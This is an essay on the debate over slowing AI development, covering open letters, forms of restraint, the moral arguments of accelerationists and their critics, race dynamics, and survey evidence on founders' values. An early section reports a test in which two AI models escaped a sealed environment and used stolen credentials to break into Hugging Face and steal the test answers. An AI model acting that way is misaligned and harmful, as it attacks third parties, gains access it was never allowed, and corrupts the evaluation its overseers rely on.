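# Why technologists resist slowing AI, and which safety arguments persuade them

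## The dispute over slowing AI, and the people it concerns

People who build, study or govern artificial intelligence (AI) disagree over whether to slow its development. They disagree partly about how likely AI systems are to slip out of human control or help someone do great harm, and how soon that might happen. They also disagree about values. Many technologists, the people who design, build, research or fund technology, have a pro-progress identity, meaning that they see themselves as people who advance technology and regard advancing it as morally good. A call to slow down can sound wrong to them before they have weighed the reasons for it. Accelerationists go further and hold that the world should develop AI faster, or at least should not slow it.

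Technologists are divided, though their positions overlap. On July 24, 2026, technology companies and investment firms signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Four days later, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the first document and hundreds of their employees signed the second, but a person can consistently agree with both. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison noted that one large company, Anthropic, had not signed the open-weights letter, though Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on such models.

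*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed slower AI development within nine hours on September 12. David Sacks, a former Trump official with influence in Silicon Valley, replied that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to go first.

### Alignment, frontier labs and self-improving AI

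A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their engineers train a model and then test how it behaves, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, and misalignment is the failure to achieve this.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a clear example from July 2026. OpenAI was giving two of its models a cybersecurity test in a sealed environment to find out how good they were at hacking. To get a high score, the models broke out, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they stole the answers to the test.

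The other worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark in June 2026, reported that as of May the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. People still chose which problems to work on. Favaro and Clark reserve the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor unaided, and they wrote that AI had not reached that point. Others use it for the partial automation already under way, so people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

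Misalignment and self-improvement make each other worse. If each generation of models helps build the next, a flaw in one may pass to its successors and grow, and engineers have less time between generations to find it. Most proposals for restraint aim to recover some of that time.

### Five forms of restraint

Restraint means any deliberate limit on the speed or direction of AI development. In its mildest form, a lab puts more people and computing power into alignment and keeps building at about the same rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, favours this because he thinks every lab underinvests in safety and would benefit from doing more. He would accept slightly slower development in exchange.

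Companies can also promise more oversight without slowing down. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

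A conditional limit lets development continue until a specified event occurs. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a system reaches the "critical" risk tier in its safety policy, and not to resume until it can build better controls. Nolan reported in July that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face breach might have met that threshold, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. The weak point of such a limit is deciding whether the condition has been met, particularly when the lab that would have to stop makes the decision. Mowshowitz wants the law to require any lab that fails safety tests to halt its frontier training until it passes them.

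Pacing means adjusting the speed of frontier development by agreement, without necessarily stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explained that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps. First, each lab gives outside evaluators the same access an employee would have. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

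How much pacing would delay AI depends on the details. In November Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable new model could help build later ones. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate the effect. His median estimate was that the proposal would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the point at which AI can automate nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If the 14-day period that Anthropic has committed to try applied throughout, it would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide, but two people who both say they favour pacing may still have very different delays in mind.

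A pause halts some kind of AI development for a set time or until a condition is met. Unlike a conditional limit, it stops work before any particular system has failed a test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. Each lab would need to verify that the others had stopped, and they note that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Someone would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes.

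A ban, the strictest form of slowdown, makes some kind of AI illegal with no set date for allowing it again. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed both to force a pause and to outlaw the most advanced AI.

The ranking from mild to strict is only rough, because a conditional limit that a lab triggers tomorrow would stop more work than a two-week waiting period. It also matters whether one developer acts alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks losing to the rest. Favaro and Clark concede that a single lab could pause immediately, but say this would mainly change which company leads.

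People also confuse wanting restraint now with wanting the means to impose it later. Favaro and Clark wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause, and that Anthropic would expect to use it if its rivals verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) reported this as "urging an industrywide pause in AI development". The employees' statement of July is easy to misread in the same way. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". A survey question about "slowing AI" that doesn't make these distinctions will group several different opinions together.

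### Who the technologists are

The word "technologist" lumps together at least four groups, whose incentives and knowledge differ.

Founders and investors have a financial stake in the outcome. The start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and General Catalyst signed the open-weights letter. Limits on open models could do serious harm to a start-up that builds its product on someone else's open model, while a limit on the largest training runs might hurt it little. The risks are nearly reversed for the founders of a frontier lab, and several of Anthropic's co-founders signed the pacing statement.

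Academic AI researchers make their reputations by publishing. They usually have less at stake in any one company's revenue, and they see less of labs' unreleased models. Survey researchers can easily find these academics through their public papers, although a list of conference authors will also include many scientists who work for companies.

Frontier lab staff know the unreleased systems best, and many own shares in the companies that build them. They also do many different jobs. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (GitHub user akrolsmir, 2026) is a copy of the list of signers made on July 28, when it had 1,134 entries. Not all of the signers are AI researchers. Besides chief scientists and alignment researchers, they include a recruiter, a labour economist, a network engineer and a salesman to the public sector. Not every signature was an act of defiance against an employer,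 since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Even so, 267 people signed anonymously, and some of them may have seen a risk in being named.

Other software engineers are by far the largest group, and most of them have no part in training frontier models. To them, AI is a tool or a source of competition for their work. An engineer who fears for her job may want AI to slow down without having an opinion about alignment.

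Because of these differences, a finding about one group may not apply to another. If lab staff worry because of what they have seen unreleased models do, an argument that rests on that experience may not persuade an outside engineer. If investors resist restraint because it threatens a particular company, a survey of professors will not reveal that reason. The groups also overlap. Amodei is a researcher, a founder and a chief executive, so a questionnaire that lets him choose only one role will leave out the others.

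### What a message can change

Four terms from research on persuasion describe how people resist a message and how a speaker might overcome that resistance. Reactance is the urge to resist a message because it seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. Solution aversion is doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Framing is presenting the same issue or request in a way that stresses some considerations over others. Moral reframing is arguing for a position by appealing to values the audience already holds. For example, a speaker might tell someone who believes in progress that alignment work is the way to secure AI's benefits.

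None of these terms determines who is right. A technologist who rejects a slowdown because China would overtake the United States may be showing solution aversion, or may have a good argument. Amodei himself accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. A change of wording can also change the request as well as the frame. Mowshowitz credits the July statement with winning signers by using the word "pacing", where earlier campaigns had called for a pause or a shutdown. But pacing is a smaller request than a pause, so it is unclear from the signatures how much the wording itself helped.

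A message can succeed in four ways that studies often fail to distinguish. Readers may like it, finding it clear, fair or convincing. They may change a belief, such as how likely they think AI is to escape control. They may come to support a policy. Or they may act, for example by signing a statement, taking a job in alignment or slowing down their own company's training.

Any of these can happen without the others. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed the July statement while saying that he did not know whether or when it might be necessary to slow AI down. His signature is good evidence that he wants a plan, but not that he wants to use it. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, added a comment to *Pacing the Frontier* warning that the effort works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse. Sacks's dare to the labs was about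 the difference between supporting a policy and acting on it. Beliefs can also change without any persuasive message. Amodei attributes his own change of mind to faster progress over the summer and to the Hugging Face breach, so a campaign that ran in the same months could easily claim credit for a change that those events caused.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys show how opinion is spread across a group if the sample resembles the group and the question specifies the form of restraint, but they are weaker evidence of why people answer as they do. Interviews record people's reasons in their own words, though only from the small number who agreed to talk. Psychologists can isolate a cause by assigning people to conditions at random, but they often study members of the public and subjects far from AI. Trials of AI risk messages are more directly relevant, but they tend to record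 people's answers minutes after reading, and those answers may not last or lead to action. The history of engineering includes whole professions that accepted real limits over decades, although events can't be rerun to see which cause mattered. An open letter records a public act, often under a real name, but doesn't show what colleagues thought if they never saw it or chose not to sign.

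## The moral arguments for speed and for restraint

Some of the technologists who oppose slowing AI have published their moral reasons. The best known is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the web-browser company Netscape and later of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is a creed of short declarations that praise technology, markets and ambition and name their enemies. His firm still promotes it, and on January 1, 2026 reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a conversation between the firm's two founders about the text.

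Andreessen drew on effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* reports that he linked to two of its anonymous leaders and adopted their picture of a battle against "decels", people who want to decelerate. Gizmodo's hostile *Marc Andreessen Is Wrong About Everything* describes the movement's central tenet as the belief that an ever faster interplay of capitalism and technology will drive social progress. In a 2022 statement of principles, e/acc's leading writer, who used the name Beff Jezos, and another pseudonymous author wrote that the movement had no particular allegiance to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. Andreessen's own reasons are more conventional, since he wants AI for what it will do for people.

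### Lives lost while waiting

Andreessen's most serious charge in the manifesto, quoted by 404 Media, is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die for lack of AI is "a form of murder".

If AI will find cures, slowing it delays them, and some of the people who die in the meantime would have lived. But the case for speed also assumes that faster AI will not itself kill people. Someone who expects a rushed system to cause a catastrophe can point to preventable deaths too. Nor does the argument justify calling the delay "murder". An official who holds back a drug for testing may bear some responsibility for deaths, but she doesn't intend them, and she is trying to prevent others.

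Twenty years before the manifesto, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar but much larger loss from delay. He argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that advanced technology could one day support a vast number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay forfeits an enormous amount of good. Yet he concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, should maximize the safety of technological development rather than its pace. If a good future would last a billion years, a one-year delay loses about a billionth of it, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of ten million years.

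Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favors speed much more, mainly because he asks a narrower question. He considers when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and counts only the interests of those already alive. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he thinks humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

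In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would cure ageing and leave everyone with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 years if x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

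By this calculation, a 97% chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Anyone who would reject the second option has reason to doubt that expected life-years capture everything that matters. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, a defender replied that concern for existing people may be one part of a fuller ethics, and so is worth analysing separately.

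Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk each year while existing people go on dying. The best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. In words, the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If it is already lower than that, waiting only costs lives.

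If the risk starts at 20% and research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months at Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that death rate is much too high. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, published in March 2026, he uses 0.75%, or about 60 million deaths a year among eight billion people. At that rate, the same formula gives a best delay of about 11 years.

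Bostrom gets 2.5% by dividing one by 40 years. This matches the average remaining lifespan, but it gives a death rate for the next few years that is more than three times too high. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out at about 0.76% a year. People now alive will die faster as they age, so the right rate lies between Bostrom's and Carlsmith's, but Carlsmith's is much closer for short delays.

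Even so, Bostrom would move quickly until developers have the real system to study, then pause for months or a few years, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers reach that point, and then to slow down as they run out of tractable problems. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### What a year's delay costs

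About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. By this rough calculation, which counts only lives, the expected lives saved by the delay would equal the lives lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by 30 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.37 percentage points.

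| Length of delay | Share of deaths AI would prevent | Total weight of future people, relative to everyone now alive | Lives lost | Break-even fall in extinction risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | half | none | 30 million | 0.37 |
| 1 year | all | none | 60 million | 0.73 |
| 1 year | a tenth | none | 6 million | 0.07 |
| 2 months | half | none | 5 million | 0.06 |
| 5 years | half | none | 150 million | 1.83 |
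| 1 year | half | ten times | 30 million | 0.03 |

The two-month row matches Lifland's median estimate of how long Amodei's proposed waiting periods would delay the full automation of AI research.

Delaying AI by a year would move the whole stream of cures back by a year, even though clinical trials are slow and new drugs take years to reach patients, as long as that lag is the same either way. Because of the lag, the patients who go without would be a later group. The loss is smaller if medicine can advance without the AI in question, which Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks is likely. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) suggested that narrow systems built for medical purposes could do much of the work on ageing. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and build AI tools instead.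 Carlsmith guesses that this approach would sacrifice more of the benefits than Aguirre hopes.

Counting future people changes the result much more. If they count for nothing, extinction is as bad as 8.2 billion deaths. If their lives together matter ten times as much as those of everyone now alive, the break-even point falls by a factor of eleven, and with Bostrom's billion-year future, the deaths from delay become almost negligible. In the LessWrong debate, a defender of Bostrom's paper observed that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live in future millennia, but this doesn't show that they are right to do so.

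Carlsmith adds the risk of other catastrophes, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which he puts at about 0.1% a year. If superintelligence would end that risk, each year of delay must also improve safety enough to offset it, which raises the first row's break-even point to 0.47 points. Giving more weight to future people doesn't remove this extra requirement, because such a catastrophe would also destroy their future, so on these assumptions the break-even point never falls below about 0.1 points a year. Carlsmith's own range is 0.1 to 1 point, and he thinks a delay could easily improve safety by that much each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

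The result depends mainly on how much a year of delay reduces the risk. If the risk is 20% and a year of research removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by two percentage points, which exceeds every one-year figure in the table. If the total risk is 0.1%, no delay can reduce it by 0.37 points. If delay raises the risk, perhaps by letting a less careful developer take the lead, giving more weight to future people makes delay look worse.

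Each further year of delay also has to reduce the risk by enough to justify waiting. Suppose the first year cuts the risk by two percentage points, the second by one, the third by half a point and the fourth by a quarter. If the break-even point is 0.37 points a year, people should wait three years and then go ahead, even though some risk remains. Carlsmith criticizes advocates of restraint who ignore this. Some would stop AI for a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast it is falling, or would demand something close to a formal proof of safety before work resumes.

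### Building as a virtue

Andreessen sees moral value in building, apart from the lives it may save. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023) quotes his description of technology as "the glory of human ambition". He admires persistence and strength and treats people who would limit technology as timid or deluded. Someone who shares these values can hear a request to slow down as an insult to their character.

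Grace found milder versions of these feelings among people who worried about AI. Those grateful for what technology had done found it painful to seem to side with the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Some disliked obstructing another person's project. Others found the attempt to build a mind so fascinating that they struggled to feel they shouldn't take part.

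She answers that someone who loves technology should be choosy about it. If advanced AI is likely to destroy the world, refusing it is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste. This argument won't persuade anyone who thinks the danger is small, because they reject its premise. But it shows that a person can value progress highly and still reject a particular technology.

Grace writes that people around her had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, and had met huge technical obstacles with enthusiasm. Yet they dismissed the idea of slowing AI down because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. She calls this a "can't do attitude" and compares it to that of a friend who doesn't want to go to the beach and finds a new obstacle each time you remove one. She argues that if the founders of AI safety had taken the same attitude to technical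 work, they would have given up in 2005.

Grace was describing the AI safety community as she knew it in 2022, and she admits that her view of it was limited. Her observation may also apply to founders and engineers, but her essay doesn't show this. There can also be good reasons for the double standard. A research team can solve a technical problem without its rivals' consent, while a slowdown depends on governments and companies that may want the opposite. Carlsmith supports work on restraint, but he thinks politics would make it harder to speed up that work with large amounts of AI labour than to speed up alignment. Still, Grace is right that people shouldn't dismiss one plan only because it is difficult when they accept equal difficulty in another.

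### Permission, precaution and nuclear power

Many technologists believe that people should be free to invent without asking permission. Andreessen names the precautionary principle as an enemy. In its strict form, it forbids anyone to introduce a possibly harmful technology until they have shown it to be safe. Capitalism Magazine's *The Coward's Epistemology* (2026) argues that nobody can prove the absence of harm, so regulators who demand such proof will block everything. The first surgical anaesthetics killed some patients, and doctors rightly asked whether the drugs were worth the risk and how to make them safer. The article calls the principle "loss aversion encoded into law", referring to the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

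That argument is strong for anaesthetics, because a hospital that lost patients could change the dose or stop using the drug, and other hospitals could learn from its mistakes. Quiggin (2023), an economist who replied to the manifesto, notes that most people want precaution for new medicines and hardly anyone wants it for new restaurant menus. How much permission a technology should need depends on how bad its worst failure could be and whether anyone could repair the damage. Nobody can learn from extinction, so a person who gives extra weight to a loss that ends all later gains isn't making the same error as someone who refuses a fair bet over ten dollars.

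Experts can also be badly wrong about their own inventions. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls Castle Bravo, an American bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, and the unexpected fallout caused many deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Carlsmith would therefore make it illegal for frontier labs to continue until a neutral third party had approved a safety case at least as detailed as those for commercial aircraft and nuclear power.

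Nuclear power is also the accelerationists' favourite example of harmful caution. Andreessen claims that the precautionary principle was invented to stop it. Historians usually trace the principle to West German environmental law of the 1970s, but his complaint doesn't depend on the principle's origin. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, mostly through air pollution, so more people died where fear of reactors kept coal plants running.

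Grace uses the same example for a different purpose. She lists nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and genetically modified food among the valuable technologies that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. She adds that American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Her list is good evidence that people can hold back a profitable technology. It also supports Andreessen's argument, because some of that restraint probably did great harm, and Grace herself calls much of it "probably-excessive". But the list doesn't show how much caution to apply to AI, since a reactor accident has never threatened everyone on Earth.

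### Who gains power from a limit

Accelerationists also distrust the people who would impose the limits. Fortune lists regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels among the enemies named in Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Regulatory capture happens when companies bend the rules in their own favour, for example to shut out smaller rivals. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, quotes Andreessen's description of his opponents as "unelected, and unaccountable".

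Carlsmith calls the danger one of his central concerns about restraint, but he thinks it is much worse in some schemes than in others. A lab that slows down on its own gives nobody new power over its rivals. A national regulator gains the power to approve or refuse, but it needn't control any AI itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft without building them, and several manufacturers still compete.

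These roles are harder to keep apart between countries. If the United States had to show an international body that its next model was safe, the evidence might reveal how the model worked, and some of the body's staff might report to Beijing. To avoid this, governments could merge their projects into one, or a dominant military power could impose limits on the rest. Either would give a small group enormous power. Checking for secret research on algorithms might also require far more intrusive surveillance than counting chips does. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the armed forces, where the public would see less of it.

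But unrestrained development can also concentrate power in whichever company or government develops advanced AI first, and extra time might help societies build checks on that power. The argument from power is therefore strongest against a single world project or a limit that one country imposes by force, and much weaker against a domestic safety test.

### Whether a rival would build it anyway

If someone will build dangerous AI regardless, restraint only affects who builds it. Amodei calls the transition to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He has since argued for pacing, so he evidently thinks developers can still influence how fast the transition happens, even if they can't prevent it.

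Grace doubts that economic forces are as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, yet nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans. She reasons that if such a valuable product could go undeveloped for 11 years by accident, people have more choice over technology than those who call it inevitable suggest.

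She also disputes the idea that AI developers are in an arms race, where each side does better by building, no matter what the other does. In her example, a side loses one unit by building. If either side builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both lose ten units. If there is no catastrophe, a side that built alone takes ten units from its rival. When its rival holds back, a side loses one unit on average by building and nothing by holding back. When its rival builds, it loses six on average by building and ten by holding back. Each side therefore does best by doing what the other does.

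Whether AI is an arms race depends on how likely catastrophe is and how much worse it would be than losing to a rival. With Grace's payoffs, building is always the better choice if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and never if it is above 90%. If a catastrophe meant losing a hundred units instead of ten, the lower threshold would drop to about 8%.

Carlsmith makes the same point with two countries. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, you have good reason to race too. If the rival is willing to wait, racing adds 40 percentage points of risk. Assuming extinction has zero value, waiting is better in that case if a shared future is worth more than about 56% as much as one your country dominates. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a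 stag only if they all cooperate. It is easier to escape than an arms race, but assuming that the other side will race can cause it to do so. Carlsmith accepts that the logic fails if a rival thinks AI is safe and races regardless.

Secret projects could also undermine an agreement to pause. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has roughly halved every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. These efficiency gains would probably slow during a pause, but automated research could speed them up. Carlsmith concludes that a broad coalition might hold for a few years, but he is much less hopeful about decades.

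Some critics of slowdowns worry more about what happens when a pause ends. If developers stop training large models while chips pile up and algorithms improve, they create an overhang, which they can later use all at once. Bostrom warns that AI might then advance explosively, in a world that had no chance to get used to weaker systems. Grace concedes that steady progress may be safer, but she knows of no decisive analysis either way. Much depends on the form of restraint. Carlsmith prefers a safety test at each new level of capability to a single pause before the race resumes, and he would tighten limits on computing power as algorithms improve.

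Another objection, which Grace attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander, is that a campaign for slower AI will mostly hold back the United States and the companies that care most about safety. She replies that Americans are not the only people who can act, and that if China is the only reason the United States won't slow down, China is in a good position to propose that both countries slow down.

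The way campaigners win allies also carries a risk. Many arguments that turn people against AI, such as lost jobs, disinformation and breaches of copyright, would have counted against many earlier technologies that did more good than harm. A technologist may reasonably fear that a coalition built on these arguments would oppose more than dangerous AI. That fear helps explain why someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously might hesitate to join, though it is no reason to ignore that risk.

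### Writers who hold both values

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, answered the manifesto in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He shares Andreessen's fear of concentrated power and much of his enthusiasm, but he thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because it could replace humans as the most capable minds on Earth. He proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools for checking claims, which make the world safer without giving one authority control over it.

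Defences take time to build, though, and speeding up that work may not be enough if AI advances faster still. In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin included a possible temporary slowdown in his programme of acceleration, suggesting that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, argues that safety is a part of progress. Technology has lengthened lives and reduced accidents, so people who believe in progress should want further gains in both. Big Think's *Chapter 3, Ode to Man*, from Crawford's *Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, describes a single human project that stretches from the first stone tool to the last colony in space. Readers can find in it the same pride in building that runs through Andreessen's manifesto, and also a reason for caution, since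 every generation adds to what would be lost if a mistake ended the project.

Crawford's position doesn't settle how much delay safety is worth, but a builder who accepts it can treat alignment as unfinished engineering and work on it without feeling that she has joined the opposition.

### Common ground and disputed facts

Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) points out that accelerationists and people who want a pause agree that AI is immensely powerful and will determine the fate of civilization. A third group, many of them academics, dismissed both views as hype and wanted to deal with present harms such as bias.

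Most of the writers discussed here also want the benefits of superintelligence eventually. Carlsmith thinks it would be a serious mistake never to build it. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares seem to favour building it after a very long delay, although their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a global ban.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. One disputed question is how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI. Carlsmith asks those who dismiss this danger what they would think of restraint if they came to take the danger seriously. Other disputed questions are how quickly the risk falls with time, whether a year now adds as much safety as a year spent studying the finished system, how many cures would arrive without the most dangerous kinds of AI, and whether the United States and China could each detect cheating by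 the other.

Evidence could narrow all of these disputes, but some differences of value would remain. Two people who agreed on every probability could still choose different launch dates because one gives more weight to people dying now and the other to people not yet born. An accelerationist who doesn't mind whether humans or machines inherit the future could accept that the risk of extinction is high and still see little reason to wait.

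## What surveys show about technologists' values and worries

Andreessen, Grace and Carlsmith speak only for themselves. Most people who build technology have never published an opinion on how fast AI should advance, but surveys reach more of them. The largest surveys cover either technologists' general values or their views on AI, but not both, so they give only indirect evidence of how a person's values affect those views.

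### Founders who support taxes and oppose regulation

In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra asked American technology founders what they want from government. They picked names at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, and 691 founders and chief executives replied, nearly all in the last week of February 2017. The researchers analysed only the answers from the about 600 who were US citizens or residents. The typical respondent was a millionaire whose company had roughly 100 employees. For comparison, the researchers also surveyed 1,152 political donors from both parties and 1,636 members of the public.

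The founders were liberal on most subjects. Three-quarters had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9% had supported Donald Trump. Some 82% wanted universal health care even if it meant higher taxes, and 76% favoured raising taxes on people who earn more than $250,000 a year. But on regulation they were more conservative than ordinary Republicans and close to Republican donors. Most thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors.

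The researchers also asked people to choose among four combinations of views. Among founders, 60% said the government should tax the wealthy to fund social programmes but should not tightly regulate business, compared with 35% of Democratic donors and 21% of Republican donors.

The founders' views are not libertarian, though people often describe founders that way. Only 24% of the founders said they would like to live in a society where the government provides nothing but defence and police, compared with 44% of Democrats in the public sample. A founder who objects to regulation may therefore care a good deal about the poor, and a critic who assumes she only wants to keep her money will probably misjudge her.

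### Self-interest, values and selection

Founders have a financial reason to oppose rules on their own industry. To find out whether they had other reasons too, Broockman and colleagues asked a random half of each sample whether it was fair for Uber to charge more when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to charge more on holidays. Among founders, 93% thought Uber's surge pricing was fair and 96% thought the florists' increases were. In the public sample, 61% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the florists' increases were unfair.

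Founders don't profit from higher flower prices, so their answers about them probably reflect a general belief that sellers may charge what buyers will pay. Founders were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating finance, health insurance, and oil and gas, and the gap was about as large as it was for drones, self-driving cars and internet data.

Founders' opposition to regulation varied by industry, though. The researchers asked some people whether government regulation "of business" does more harm than good, and asked others the same about a particular industry. Founders asked about the financial industry agreed less than those asked about business in general, by an average of half a point on a four-point scale. For drug companies, the gap was more than a third of a point. Perhaps founders saw more danger in banks and drugs, or perhaps they minded rules less when the rules applied to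 somebody else. A founder who accepts rules for dangerous products might also accept them for a dangerous AI model.

The experiment doesn't completely rule out self-interest, because anyone who runs a company sets prices and might not want the public to think that raising them is unfair. The results also don't show that founders are biased, since people who have run companies may know more than others about what rules cost.

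The researchers therefore looked at people who had no company to protect. In March 2018 they surveyed undergraduates at Stanford, the university that produces the most technology founders in the United States. Among computer science students, 57% chose both redistribution and light regulation, compared with 39% of biology students. The computer science figure was almost the same as the founders'. These students also agreed with founders that Uber and the florists were being fair. Their views on unions, with which they had little experience, were closer to those of other Democrats.

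Some of these students presumably hoped to get rich, but that hardly explains why they also supported taxing the rich. Broockman and colleagues concluded that the technology industry partly attracts people who already like markets and entrepreneurs. This is plausible, but a single survey can't establish whether the students brought their views to Stanford or picked them up there from classmates and teachers.

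Research on engineering students suggests that training can also affect values. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech followed more than 300 students at four American colleges. During their studies, they came to attach less importance to professional and ethical responsibility, understanding the consequences of technology and related public concerns. Cech blamed a culture that treats social questions as separate from real engineering. But Bielefeldt and Canney (2016) tracked engineering students' sense of social responsibility at five institutions and found no significant change in more than half of the students. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Cech's result may depend on the colleges she chose or on what she measured.

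If selection explains most of the difference, an ethics course may change little, and people who want founders to support restraint will have to appeal to the values founders already hold. If training explains most of it, universities could change the attitudes of the next generation of engineers.

### Liberty, merit and party politics

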